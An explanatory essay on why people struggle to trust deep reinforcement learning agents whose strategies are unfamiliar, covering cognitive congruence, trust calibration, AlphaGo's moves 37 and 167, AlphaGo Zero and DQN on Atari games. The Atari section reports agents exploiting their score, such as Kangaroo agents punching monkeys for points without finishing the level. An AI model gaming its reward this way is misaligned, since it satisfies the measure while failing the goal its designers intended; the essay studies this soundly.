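# Human trust in learned strategies that people do not recognise: AlphaGo's moves and deep reinforcement learning on Atari games

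## What cognitive congruence is and how it bears on trust

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players of the board game Go and outscored people at many Atari video games. They sometimes use strategies that no person taught them and that experienced players do not recognise. People who watch such a program, work with it or are responsible for what it does may then be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar choice is a discovery or a blunder. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won its second game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of its 37th move, which professional commentators had at first taken for a mistake.

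*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a volume written for the leaders of the US Air Force, uses the term cognitive congruence for what is missing in such cases. It is the degree to which a machine and a person represent a problem and work through it in corresponding ways. A representation consists of the objects, features and relations used to reason about a situation. A chess player and a chess program may both describe a position in terms of pieces and threatened squares, and so partly share a representation, but work through it differently, with the player weighing three candidate moves and the program searching through millions.

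The companion term is cognitive transparency, the degree to which a person can follow the machine's reasoning and actions. A machine can be transparent without being congruent. For example, a route planner that compares every possible road plans differently from a driver, but a driver can easily follow it if it displays the roads and their travel times.

### The Air Force account

Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the US Air Force from 2015 to 2018, and his co-authors draw on long experience with simpler automation. They argue that operators will not use a machine just because it is competent; they must also trust it. Operators need better grounds for trust in combat than in a warehouse, where a failure may mean only a dropped pallet. The co-authors therefore ask designers to think about trust from the beginning. To achieve congruence, they advise, a system should approach a problem much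 as a proficient person does. Whether or not designers can achieve that, they should give the operator some way to trace how the system reached its decision, which makes transparency the fallback where congruence is missing.

They explain why congruence should matter using the idea of a frame, which they take from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. A frame is a remembered outline of a typical situation, with fixed features at the top and slots for particulars below. A driver in a traffic jam thinks "late for work" in the frame of a morning commute and "late for the film" in the frame of an evening out. A person and a machine that share a frame can interpret the same event in the same way, or infer the same outcome from different but related evidence. They may still disagree when each has noticed something different and drawn a different conclusion, but they are at least considering the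 same situation and can settle the conflict.

Without a common frame, the disagreement may go unnoticed. According to the Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, many of the airliner accidents of the 1990s that involved automation happened when the crew and the flight management computer had different goals. For example, the pilots might be trying to stay on the descent path to the runway while the computer was executing a go-around, which takes the aircraft back up for a second attempt at landing.

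The Air Force volume's claim that unfamiliar reasoning is itself a barrier to trust comes from the same study. The Defense Science Board lists a "lack of human-analog sensing and thinking by the machine" among the characteristics that can undermine a human-machine team. It gives two causes. A machine may have different sensors and data from its human teammates and so make different assumptions about the situation. Some algorithms, including deep neural networks, may also take "a strikingly different path" to a decision than a person would. Zacharias and colleagues reword the heading as a lack of "analogical 'thinking'", which is a little misleading because the Board's concern has nothing to do with reasoning by analogy. They add that a person who sees a machine approach a problem in an unhuman way worries that the method is faulty or that nobody has validated it.

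That worry is reasonable. Zacharias and colleagues explain why systems that learn from data can be good on average but unreliable in individual cases. Training optimises such a system for an objective function, a numerical score such as the average squared error, and the score does not require the system to understand the task as a person does. Its knowledge does not readily match human knowledge of the same task.

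This account of trust is well argued, but it is a position more than a finding. The authors leave open how to define a frame precisely enough for both a person and a machine to hold it, and they offer no scale for measuring congruence. They have more evidence for transparency, and cite several studies in which people trusted a system more when they understood its decisions better. Some of these studies looked at the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. But more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and an accurate understanding of a poor system ought to lower trust in it. Some researchers go further and hold that a good record makes understanding unnecessary.

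### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this literature defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", a definition that the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave in 1995. The trusting party is willing because they expect the other to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other. A passenger asleep on a flight trusts the pilots in this sense, whereas an engineer who checks every output of a program before using it does not need to trust the program much.

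Reliance, unlike trust, is the act of using a system or following its advice. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review on which much later work builds, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with an intention in between. They point to several reasons why trust may not lead to reliance. Operators may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Their confidence in their own skill also matters. In work that Lee and See cite, people were more likely to leave an automated aid unused than a human one, although they reported preferring the automated aid. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do, and a result about either trust or reliance need not hold for the other.

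Designers want trust to be calibrated, because neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes trust as calibrated when it corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Zacharias and colleagues draw the same idea as a square with reliability along one side and trust along the other. High trust in a reliable system is appropriate, and so is low trust in an unreliable one. High trust in an unreliable system and low trust in a reliable one are both errors, with different consequences.

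Overtrust, high trust in a system that does not merit it, leads to accidents. In one case from the Air Force volume, a DC-10 airliner landed at Kennedy Airport about 50 knots too fast and touched down halfway along the runway. The probable cause was a faulty automatic throttle, and the crew, who were apparently not watching the airspeed, did not notice. Another case is the first death of a driver in a Tesla on autopilot. US accident investigators blamed a truck driver for failing to yield, but also the car driver's overreliance on the automation and a design that allowed him to stay disengaged for long periods.

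Undertrust mainly harms performance. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. A learned strategy that people do not recognise can cause undertrust, because an operator who mistakes a good decision for an error will override it.

Even a well-chosen single level of trust may be too crude. Lee and See add two further measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When it is high, a large drop in what the system can do produces a large drop in trust. Specificity is how far a person's trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Both matter for an agent that is excellent in the situations it met in training and poor in rare ones, because the right amount of trust changes with the situation. People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily trust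 it too much. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for the others, when the automation's reliability stayed constant.

Lee and See sort the evidence people use to decide how far to trust a machine into three kinds. Performance is what the system does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and results. Process is how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether it is serving that end now. These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and his colleagues found people look for in one another.

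People also use one kind of evidence to make up for the lack of another. An operator who sees a controller hold a temperature steady infers something about how it works, and one who has read the designer's intentions forms expectations about results. If what they later observe contradicts these inferences, they trust the system less. Trust that rests on several bases tends to be more robust than trust that rests on only one, which can be fragile.

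Observers of an agent with an unfamiliar strategy are in that fragile position. They can look up its record and may know what its designers wanted, but they know almost nothing about its process, and the little they infer from watching is liable to be wrong. Lewis, Li and Sycara (2020), in *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork*, note that human factors research has paid less attention to purpose and process than to performance, although process is crucial to teamwork because teammates have to predict one another. They also describe trust as building up over stretches of success and falling sharply when the system fails. That pattern does not require the failure to be real, so if observers mistake a sound decision for a blunder, their trust should fall as it would after a real one, at least until the outcome shows that the decision was sound.

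### Familiar behaviour and familiar reasoning

Congruence, as the Air Force researchers define it, concerns representations and processes. A machine's actions are weak evidence about either, so a machine that acts as a person would may not think as a person would. Behaviour and reasoning can each be familiar or unfamiliar, which gives four combinations.

| | Familiar reasoning | Unfamiliar reasoning |
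|---|---|---|
| **Familiar behaviour** | A program that applies an accountant's own rules to a tax return and reaches the figure the accountant expected | An image classifier that labels wolves correctly because it has learned to detect snow |
| **Unfamiliar behaviour** | A navigation system that sends a driver down a back road because it has data on an accident ahead | A Go program whose move matches no pattern that professionals know and comes from no line of thought they would follow |

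The accountant's program raises few problems of trust because people can predict it from their own understanding, including when it is likely to go wrong. The detour makes sense to the driver once they learn about the accident, so a short message is enough to repair trust. No such message is available for the Go move, but its strangeness at least makes observers cautious, and they may check it, wait for the outcome or refuse to follow it.

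People get no such warning from the wolf classifier. Lewis and colleagues use this well-known example to show how biased data can mislead a system whose algorithm is working correctly. Every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow, and the classifier labelled a wolf without snow a dog. For wolves in snow, it gave the same answer a person would. Someone who had seen only those answers would think it knew what a wolf looks like and expect it to recognise one on grass. Lee and See describe this inference from performance to process, which here leads to overtrust. People who do not know how a machine solves a problem assume that it does so as they would, and familiar behaviour gives them no reason to revise that assumption. They discover the error only when conditions change in a way that matters to the machine's reasoning but not to theirs.

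Such changes can be very small. Lewis and colleagues also recall a 2013 experiment in which researchers altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network then classified a yellow school bus and a white dog as ostriches. The network had given the same answers as people on ordinary photographs, but its underlying representations were different from theirs. In both examples an observer can at least see that the answer is wrong. With a loan decision, or a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend, even a faulty conclusion is hard to spot.

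Conversation makes the effect stronger. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychoanalyst by matching patterns in what a person typed and substituting words into stock replies. Many users were taken in. Zacharias and colleagues conclude that people who cannot see how a system reasons may attribute capabilities to it that it does not have, and they warn designers against making systems too humanlike. They call excessive human likeness "too much transparency", which seems backwards, because ELIZA had too little transparency. Its users saw familiar conversation but nothing of the mechanism that produced it. A designer can make an agent's actions more humanlike without making its reasoning more humanlike, and people may then find the agent more comfortable to work with but become worse at guessing when it will fail.

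### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The way a program learns can lead it to reason differently from people. In reinforcement learning, the learner, called the agent, makes a sequence of decisions. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, called the state, such as the position of the stones on a Go board or the picture on a video game screen. It then selects an action, such as placing a stone or pushing a joystick left. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is positive for good outcomes, negative for bad ones and very often zero. The reward can be points in a video game, or plus one for winning a game of Go and minus one for losing it.

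An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. At the start of training, the policy may be close to random. Lewis and colleagues describe training as exploration of the space of possible strategies: the agent tries actions, receives positive or negative feedback, and gradually forms a policy that obtains the most reward. Designers specify the reward but not the strategy, and the reward contains no information about how a person would obtain it.

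Since an action may pay off only much later, the agent has to weigh present against future rewards. The usual method is discounting, which shrinks a reward by a constant factor for every step of delay. The quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible is the discounted return:

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + γ³·r(t+4) + …

Here r(t+1) is the reward immediately after the action at step t, r(t+2) is the reward one step later, and so on. The designers choose the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one action earns 2 points immediately and another earns 10 points twenty steps later. If γ is 0.9, the later 10 points count for only about 1.2, so the agent does better by taking the 2. If γ is 0.99, they count for about 8.2, so it does better by waiting. A spectator who sees the agent pass up two easy points can't tell from that move alone whether it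 is pursuing a larger reward or hasn't learned that the points are there.

The agent cannot know its future rewards, so it learns to estimate them. The value of a state is the return the agent expects from that state onwards if it follows its policy. The value of a particular action in a state is called the Q-value, and a simple policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. After acting, the agent can compare its earlier estimate with the reward it received and its estimate for the new state, then correct the earlier estimate slightly. Over many repetitions, these corrections pass information about distant rewards back to the decisions that led to them.

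Go and video games have too many states to list these estimates in a table, as one could for a few hundred states, and most positions that come up are new to the agent. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. The network takes the state as input and outputs values or preferences among actions. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs lead to higher returns. The network also develops its own internal representation of the state, built from features of the board or screen that have helped to predict reward, which may not be the features a player would name.

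Older programs were easier to question. Lewis and colleagues mention Teiresias, a 1970s system that explained its conclusions by displaying the chain of rules behind them, so a person who disagreed could point to the rule at fault. A trained network has no such chain to display. Its designers can read every weight and still, as Lewis and colleagues put it, find its inner logic difficult to understand. They can also see that the agent values one move at 0.62 and another at 0.58, but these numbers come without reasons that a player could examine.

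## How AlphaGo came to play moves that experts misread

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every possible game. AlphaGo uses neural networks to narrow the choice and a search to try out moves before it plays one. The search keeps a tally of every move it tries. One can use this tally to follow how a strange move rises from the bottom of the list of candidates to the top, even though nobody can say why the networks value a position as they do.

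*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the method behind the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil in October 2015. The paper appeared in *Nature* six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol. The version that played Lee worked in much the same way, with larger networks and longer training.

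### Two networks and a search

AlphaGo's developers trained its policy network, which proposes moves, on about 30 million positions from games that strong amateurs had played on an internet server. For each position, the network gave every legal move a probability, and training adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the move the person had played. This rewarded imitation, whether or not the human move was good. On positions it had not been trained on, the network's top-ranked move matched the human move 57 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program.

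The developers then copied the network and improved the copy by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against versions of itself. It received a reward only at the end of each game, according to whether it had won. The copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games, but the finished program used the original because the search worked better with it. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo's first suggestions in any position were therefore still those of human amateurs.

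The improved copy supplied the games for training the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. A value network trained on human games had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, so the developers generated 30 million new games and took one position from each. Every game contained one move picked at random from all the legal ones, and the network learned from the position right after it. This gave it practice in judging boards that sensible human play would hardly ever produce. For the version that beat Lee, the whole program, including its search, played the training games.

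A method called Monte Carlo tree search combines the networks. It runs a large number of simulations from the current position, each with the same steps:

1. The program follows moves that are already in its tree of possible continuations, choosing among them by a fixed rule, until it comes to the edge of the tree.
2. When it has reached a new position often enough, it adds the position to the tree and stores the policy network's probability for each move there.
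3. It evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and a small, crude policy plays the game out to the end at great speed, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo gives the two results equal weight.
4. It passes the result back along the path, so that every move on the way has a running average of what the search has found beyond it.

The rule in the first step is to pick the move with the highest score:

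Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far. P is the move's prior, which is the probability the policy network gives it. N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and n is the number of visits to this one. The constant c, which was 5 in AlphaGo, sets how much the search explores. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with few visits relative to their prior. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows as the search visits other moves. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

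This broadly resembles how a strong player notices a few candidate moves, reads ahead on some of them and judges the resulting positions. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov, and they call its approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". AlphaGo could also agree with expert judgement. In an informal game, Fan gave a different reply from the one AlphaGo had predicted, but in his commentary afterwards he preferred the predicted one. By the standard of cognitive congruence, AlphaGo improved on Deep Blue, at least in its broad design, but it still played moves that professionals could not recognise.

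### How a search can overrule the human prior

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A move's value is its chance of winning, from 0 to 1, and only two moves matter. Move A is natural, with a prior of 0.30 and a value of 0.52. Move B is one that hardly anybody would play, with a prior of 0.0001. Its value is set to 0.50 until the search tries it, and then turns out to be 0.56.

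| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.669 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.567 | 0.516 |
| about 6,100 | 6,100 | 0 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| one more | 6,100 | 1 | 0.539 | 0.580 |
| about 12,300 | 6,100 | 6,200 | 0.547 | 0.560 |

For about the first 6,100 simulations, the search tries only A. As A's visits increase, its bonus shrinks and B's slowly grows, until their scores meet and the search tries B for the first time. B's score jumps, and all the following simulations go to B. After about 12,300 simulations, B has more visits than A, so AlphaGo would play it even though the policy network gave it a very low probability.

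The delay can still be decisive, because a search that stopped after 5,000 simulations would never have tried B. If the first evaluation of B had been 0.45, because the move's benefit only appears several turns later, B's score would have dropped and the search would not have returned to it until about simulation 90,000. AlphaGo's values run from −1 to +1, with untried moves at 0. On that scale the gaps are twice as wide, and the search would first try B after about 11,600 simulations. That number is practical for AlphaGo, whose distributed version had 1,202 processors, since a single processor thread can play about 1,000 rollouts a second from an empty board.

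### Move 37

AlphaGo played black in game 2, on 10 March 2016. Lee had just placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line nearer the centre. A shoulder hit presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, where the opponent usually gains territory. In return, the attacker gets stones that face the centre and may be useful in later fighting.

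Players often make shoulder hits against stones on the third line. To make one against a stone on the fourth line, the attacker has to play on the fifth. Players have traditionally considered this a bad trade, because it gives the opponent an extra line of territory and the stones on the fifth line do not gain enough influence in the centre to make up for it.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, who was commentating in English, called the move "creative" and "unique". Most professionals would not have considered it. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, a personal web page about the game, also reports that Redmond thought it was a mistake and quotes Fan Hui as saying "It's not a human move." The page puts the stone on the wrong point of the board, so its quotations need some caution. On a Go forum that day, a user in the thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* passed on hearsay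 that Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, though this may have been a different move. Lee took about 15 minutes to play his reply.

There were reasons to think the move was a mistake. No program before AlphaGo had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and experts had found errors in its games against Fan only five months earlier. Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he expected an easy victory. Given that record, a move that breaks a well-tested principle is more likely to be a blunder than a discovery. The main evidence against that reading was AlphaGo's win in Game 1 the day before.

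After the match Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. David Silver, the Nature paper's first author, gave the figure in an interview with Wired. It does not come from the paper, which appeared before the game. It is presumably the policy network's prior for the move, which would make it an estimate rather than a count. The network had learned from amateurs, and its first guess was wrong in more than four positions out of ten. Such a small probability is also very hard to check against real games. Still, the figure suggests that the part of AlphaGo that had learned from people ranked the move about as low as the commentators did. The search then overrode that ranking, as with move B.

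*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post that works through the Nature paper, argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, because the rollout policy had learned only from human games. This is plausible but does not quite follow, because a rollout begins after the unusual move, and ordinary moves from there may be enough to show that the position is good. The post argues more convincingly that AlphaGo could easily have missed the move. Training involved a lot of chance, and if self-play had never led to similar positions, the value network might not have learned what they were worth.

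The move was also hard to judge because part of its purpose was elsewhere on the board. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written on the day of the game, lists other breaches of convention. At move 13 AlphaGo played at the top of the board, when professionals would first have extended along the bottom. Move 15 was a peep, a threat to cut between two enemy stones, which players usually save until much later and never make without first extending along the bottom. AlphaGo added a stone at the bottom with move 29, and Kierulf thought the shoulder hit then made the whole formation work. AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory there. Commentators who judged each move separately would have counted several errors in a plan that turned out to be sound.

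The professional commentators also had trouble judging the game as a whole. According to the American Go E-Journal, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo had estimated a high chance of winning from the midway point, when the commentators could not tell who was ahead. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading. But An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, thought that control had changed hands several times before the endgame. He admired the shoulder hit at move 37 but called Lee's answer "exquisite". It is therefore uncertain how much move 37 contributed to the win, although popular accounts often treat it as decisive.

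Later evidence suggests that the move itself was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a newer program, which would have played the same shoulder hit after one other exchange of moves. However, KataGo also learned by self-play and tree search, and two programs trained in similar ways may share their mistakes.

Move 37 was not AlphaGo's only surprising move. DeepMind asked Fan Hui to write commentaries on the five match games and on three games that AlphaGo had played against itself shortly before the match, with analysis by the 9-dan professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assures readers that White's 20th move in one of the self-play games is not a misprint, and adds that Black's 13th would strike professionals as soft.

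DeepMind (2017) later summed up the program's style as "a lack of preconceptions". This describes the moves fairly but is misleading about how the program worked. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee had preconceptions in its policy network, which directed nearly all the early simulations to moves that people would play. Unlike a human player, it could test those preconceptions thousands of times before each move.

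### Winning chances and margins

A much simpler reason some of AlphaGo's moves looked odd is that people watching Go tend to assume both players want as many points as they can get. AlphaGo's reward was plus one for any win, whether by half a point or by fifty, and its training did not discount rewards for delay, so larger or earlier wins earned no extra reward.

Its developers illustrated the consequence with a choice between two lines of play. The first has an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points, and the second has a 99 per cent chance of winning by 1.5 points. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the expected reward is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 for the first line and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for the second, so AlphaGo chooses the second despite its smaller margin.

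Professionals also need only half a point to win, but they can't estimate their chances to within a few per cent, so they count territory and treat a comfortable lead as protection against later errors. A move that gives points away therefore looks like a mistake to them, even when it removes the last risk of losing.

AlphaGo's move 167 in the same game is the best-known case. It seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators thought it was a blatant error. An Younggil later wondered whether such a "slack" move should "more accurately be viewed as a declaration of victory". Lee resigned after move 211.

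An's reading depends on the program's estimate being right. A program that wrongly estimates that it is ahead will give up points in the same way, and a spectator who has learned to read slack moves as a sign of strength will be wrongly reassured. AlphaGo could lose, as it did in game 4 after Lee's surprising move 78.

Still, this kind of strangeness is fairly easy to clear up. Someone who knows what AlphaGo maximises and can see its estimate of the winning chances has most of what they need to understand move 167. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reported that the published commentaries included such estimates. The same information helps much less with move 37, because it shows that AlphaGo rated the move as likely to work but doesn't explain what the stone on the fifth line was for.

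### AlphaGo Zero

The program that beat Lee had started from human games, so its play could be seen as an improved form of human Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games. It received the rules and the position of the stones, and began by playing at random against itself. It had none of the ready-made features that earlier versions had used, such as whether a move captures stones in a particular standard way.

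AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which gives both a probability p for each move and a value v for the position. For every move of a self-play game it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, with the same kind of selection rule as before but without rollouts. The search produces its own probabilities, written π, from the share of visits that each move received. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

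l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for predicting the wrong winner, where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The second, summed over all moves a, penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising. Its c is a different constant from the one in the search. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would alone, so the network has a slightly better player to learn from. Each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger.

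In the AlphaGo that beat Lee, the prior came from human games, so the search had to overcome a low prior every time it found a move such as the fifth-line shoulder hit. In AlphaGo Zero, a move that the search has promoted gets a higher prior in the next round of training. A move that was at first unlikely can become a regular choice within hours, because the program does not train on human games that would favour more familiar moves.

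After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017) say in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was stronger because it was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. The 100–0 score is weak evidence for that, because the new program also had a better network design, which accounted for a large part of the gain in the team's own tests. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same design and learning method, but started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

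AlphaGo Zero learned much of what people know about Go without ever seeing a human game, so a good deal of human Go theory reflects the game itself and not just the habits of its players. Silver and colleagues describe its progress over the three days. After three hours it chased captures greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence and the life and death of groups of stones. It also found standard corner sequences, known as joseki, that professionals had worked out over generations. At one stage it most often played a corner invasion common in professional games, but it later switched to a variation nobody had known.

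AlphaGo Zero learned in a less familiar order. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture and the other keeps escaping, in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. Ladders are among the first things beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. This is probably because a person can grasp the repeating pattern and imagine how it continues, while the program had to learn its consequences from examples. Earlier versions had received the outcome of ladders as an input. A teacher would assume that a human player as strong as AlphaGo Zero was before it mastered ladders could already read them.

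These descriptions are based on AlphaGo Zero's moves and do not show whether its network represents a position in terms of influence or territory. The team also measured how often its moves matched those of professionals. They trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves, and it did so more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network. The second network was a much weaker player, however, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues infer that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". Agreement with professionals is a rough measure, because many positions have several good moves and a program can choose a different one from a professional without playing a different kind of Go.

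The human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win professional games. AlphaGo Zero learned to estimate winning chances from games against itself, so it might give good chances to a position that a professional would lose. A person who played one move it recommended and then continued alone could not count on its estimate.

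## How Atari agents come to play unlike people

AlphaGo's search keeps a tally that shows how an unlikely move overtook a natural one. Most Atari agents do not search, so they have no tally to inspect. A neural network takes in the picture on the screen and outputs the next joystick movement. But the games are simple enough that researchers can recolour an object or freeze an opponent and see what happens to the score. These tests have revealed much about what the agents' play depends on.

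### The deep Q-network

Many later Atari agents build on the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They gave it no information about the individual games, only the screen image, the change in score, a signal when a game ended and the set of possible joystick actions. They used the same design and settings for seven games, with one small exception.

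The console draws 60 pictures a second. DQN received every fourth one, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and repeated its last action in between, so it made 15 decisions a second. For Space Invaders, the developers used every third picture instead, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth. The network's input was the last four pictures it had received, which span about a fifth of a second, and it had no memory of anything earlier. It output one Q-value for each of the 4 to 18 available actions and usually took the action with the highest.

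Training moves each Q-value towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that follows action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that results. The maximum is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor. The loss is the squared difference, (target − Q(s, a))². Suppose the network's Q-value for "left" is 2.0, the move earns 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has a Q-value of 1.5. If γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, and training changes the weights so that the Q-value for "left" rises a little.

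Successive frames are very similar, which makes them poor training material. DQN therefore stored its latest million steps and learned from 32 of them at a time, drawn at random. It began by acting entirely at random, and after a million frames it still chose one action in ten at random, to try actions its estimates did not favour. The better-known version that Mnih and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015 played 49 games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this version computed its targets with a frozen copy of the network, which the developers updated only occasionally, so that the targets did not shift with every correction.

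In 2013 Mnih and colleagues compared DQN's average score with the median score of an expert player who had practised each game for about two hours.

| Game | DQN | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Qbert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |

"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" attributes DQN's poor results in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for strategies that extend over a long time. The paper also plots DQN's value estimate, its forecast of future reward, during 30 frames of Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, though a person would probably see the enemy first as a danger. It peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit the enemy and fell back once the enemy was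 gone.

### Where Atari agents stand now

Researchers usually convert scores to a scale on which 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. DQN's 168 points in Breakout are about 5.6 on this scale. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) warns that a few games that are easy for agents, including Breakout and Boxing, produce values so high that they distort a simple average.

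*Agent57* (2020) presented an agent that scored above the human reference in all 57 games in the usual set, but it needed an enormous amount of practice. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 scored only 3,807 points in Qbert after a billion frames and about 437,600 after 90 billion, which is more than 47 years of continuous play. A newer agent, MEME, reached about 96,200 after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play.

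Whether an Atari agent counts as "superhuman" depends on which people it is compared with and how fast they had to play. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the professional scores from the 2015 paper that most researchers still use. The professional won at Pong by 14.6 points on average, whereas the expert of 2013 had lost by 3. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of people who played almost frame by frame, with time to think. They scored about 35 times as high as the human players in earlier research.

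Some games remain hard for agents. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent on ten games where progress has been slow, using 200 million frames from a single running copy of each. Its median score was 0.69 on the human scale. No agent in their comparison got a positive score in Pitfall!, a game of jungle exploration. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained on a single game ranked first in 14 of 16 games, ahead of general-purpose models that take in pictures and text, although each test lasted only 30 seconds.

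### How rewards and discounting shape play

An Atari agent is rewarded for its score, which may not reflect the goal of the game. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) points out that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. They get fairly high scores without finishing the level, and a spectator who knows the story would think they had gone wrong.

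Designers often alter the score as well. Points vary greatly between games, and large rewards produce large corrections that can make training unstable. Mnih and colleagues therefore counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training, which researchers call reward clipping. They noted that the agent then cannot tell large rewards from small ones.

Ms. Pac-Man, a game that researchers also use in experiments with observers, shows what this can do. A dot is worth 10 points and the first ghost that the player catches is worth 200. After clipping, both are worth 1. Suppose there is one catchable ghost to the left and two dots to the right, all equally near:

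| | Left: one ghost | Right: two dots |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the game | 200 | 20 |
| Reward after clipping | 1 | 2 |

An agent that has learned its task perfectly goes right, passing up 180 points. Someone watching sees no reason for this and may conclude that the agent overlooked the ghost or is afraid of it.

Unclipped rewards can also produce odd play. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) did not clip the scores, and their agents concentrated on whatever scored the most points, sometimes neglecting the main objective. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the high-scoring mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies emerge to score points by killing them, but it could not detect when the invincibility ran out.

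Lintunen and Machado use a gentler method, in which the network learns values on a compressed scale. A positive return x becomes roughly √(x + 1) − 1, so 10 points become about 2.3 and 200 points about 13.2. The agent converts its estimates back to the original scale before it chooses an action, so the 200-point ghost is still worth far more than the 10-point dot.

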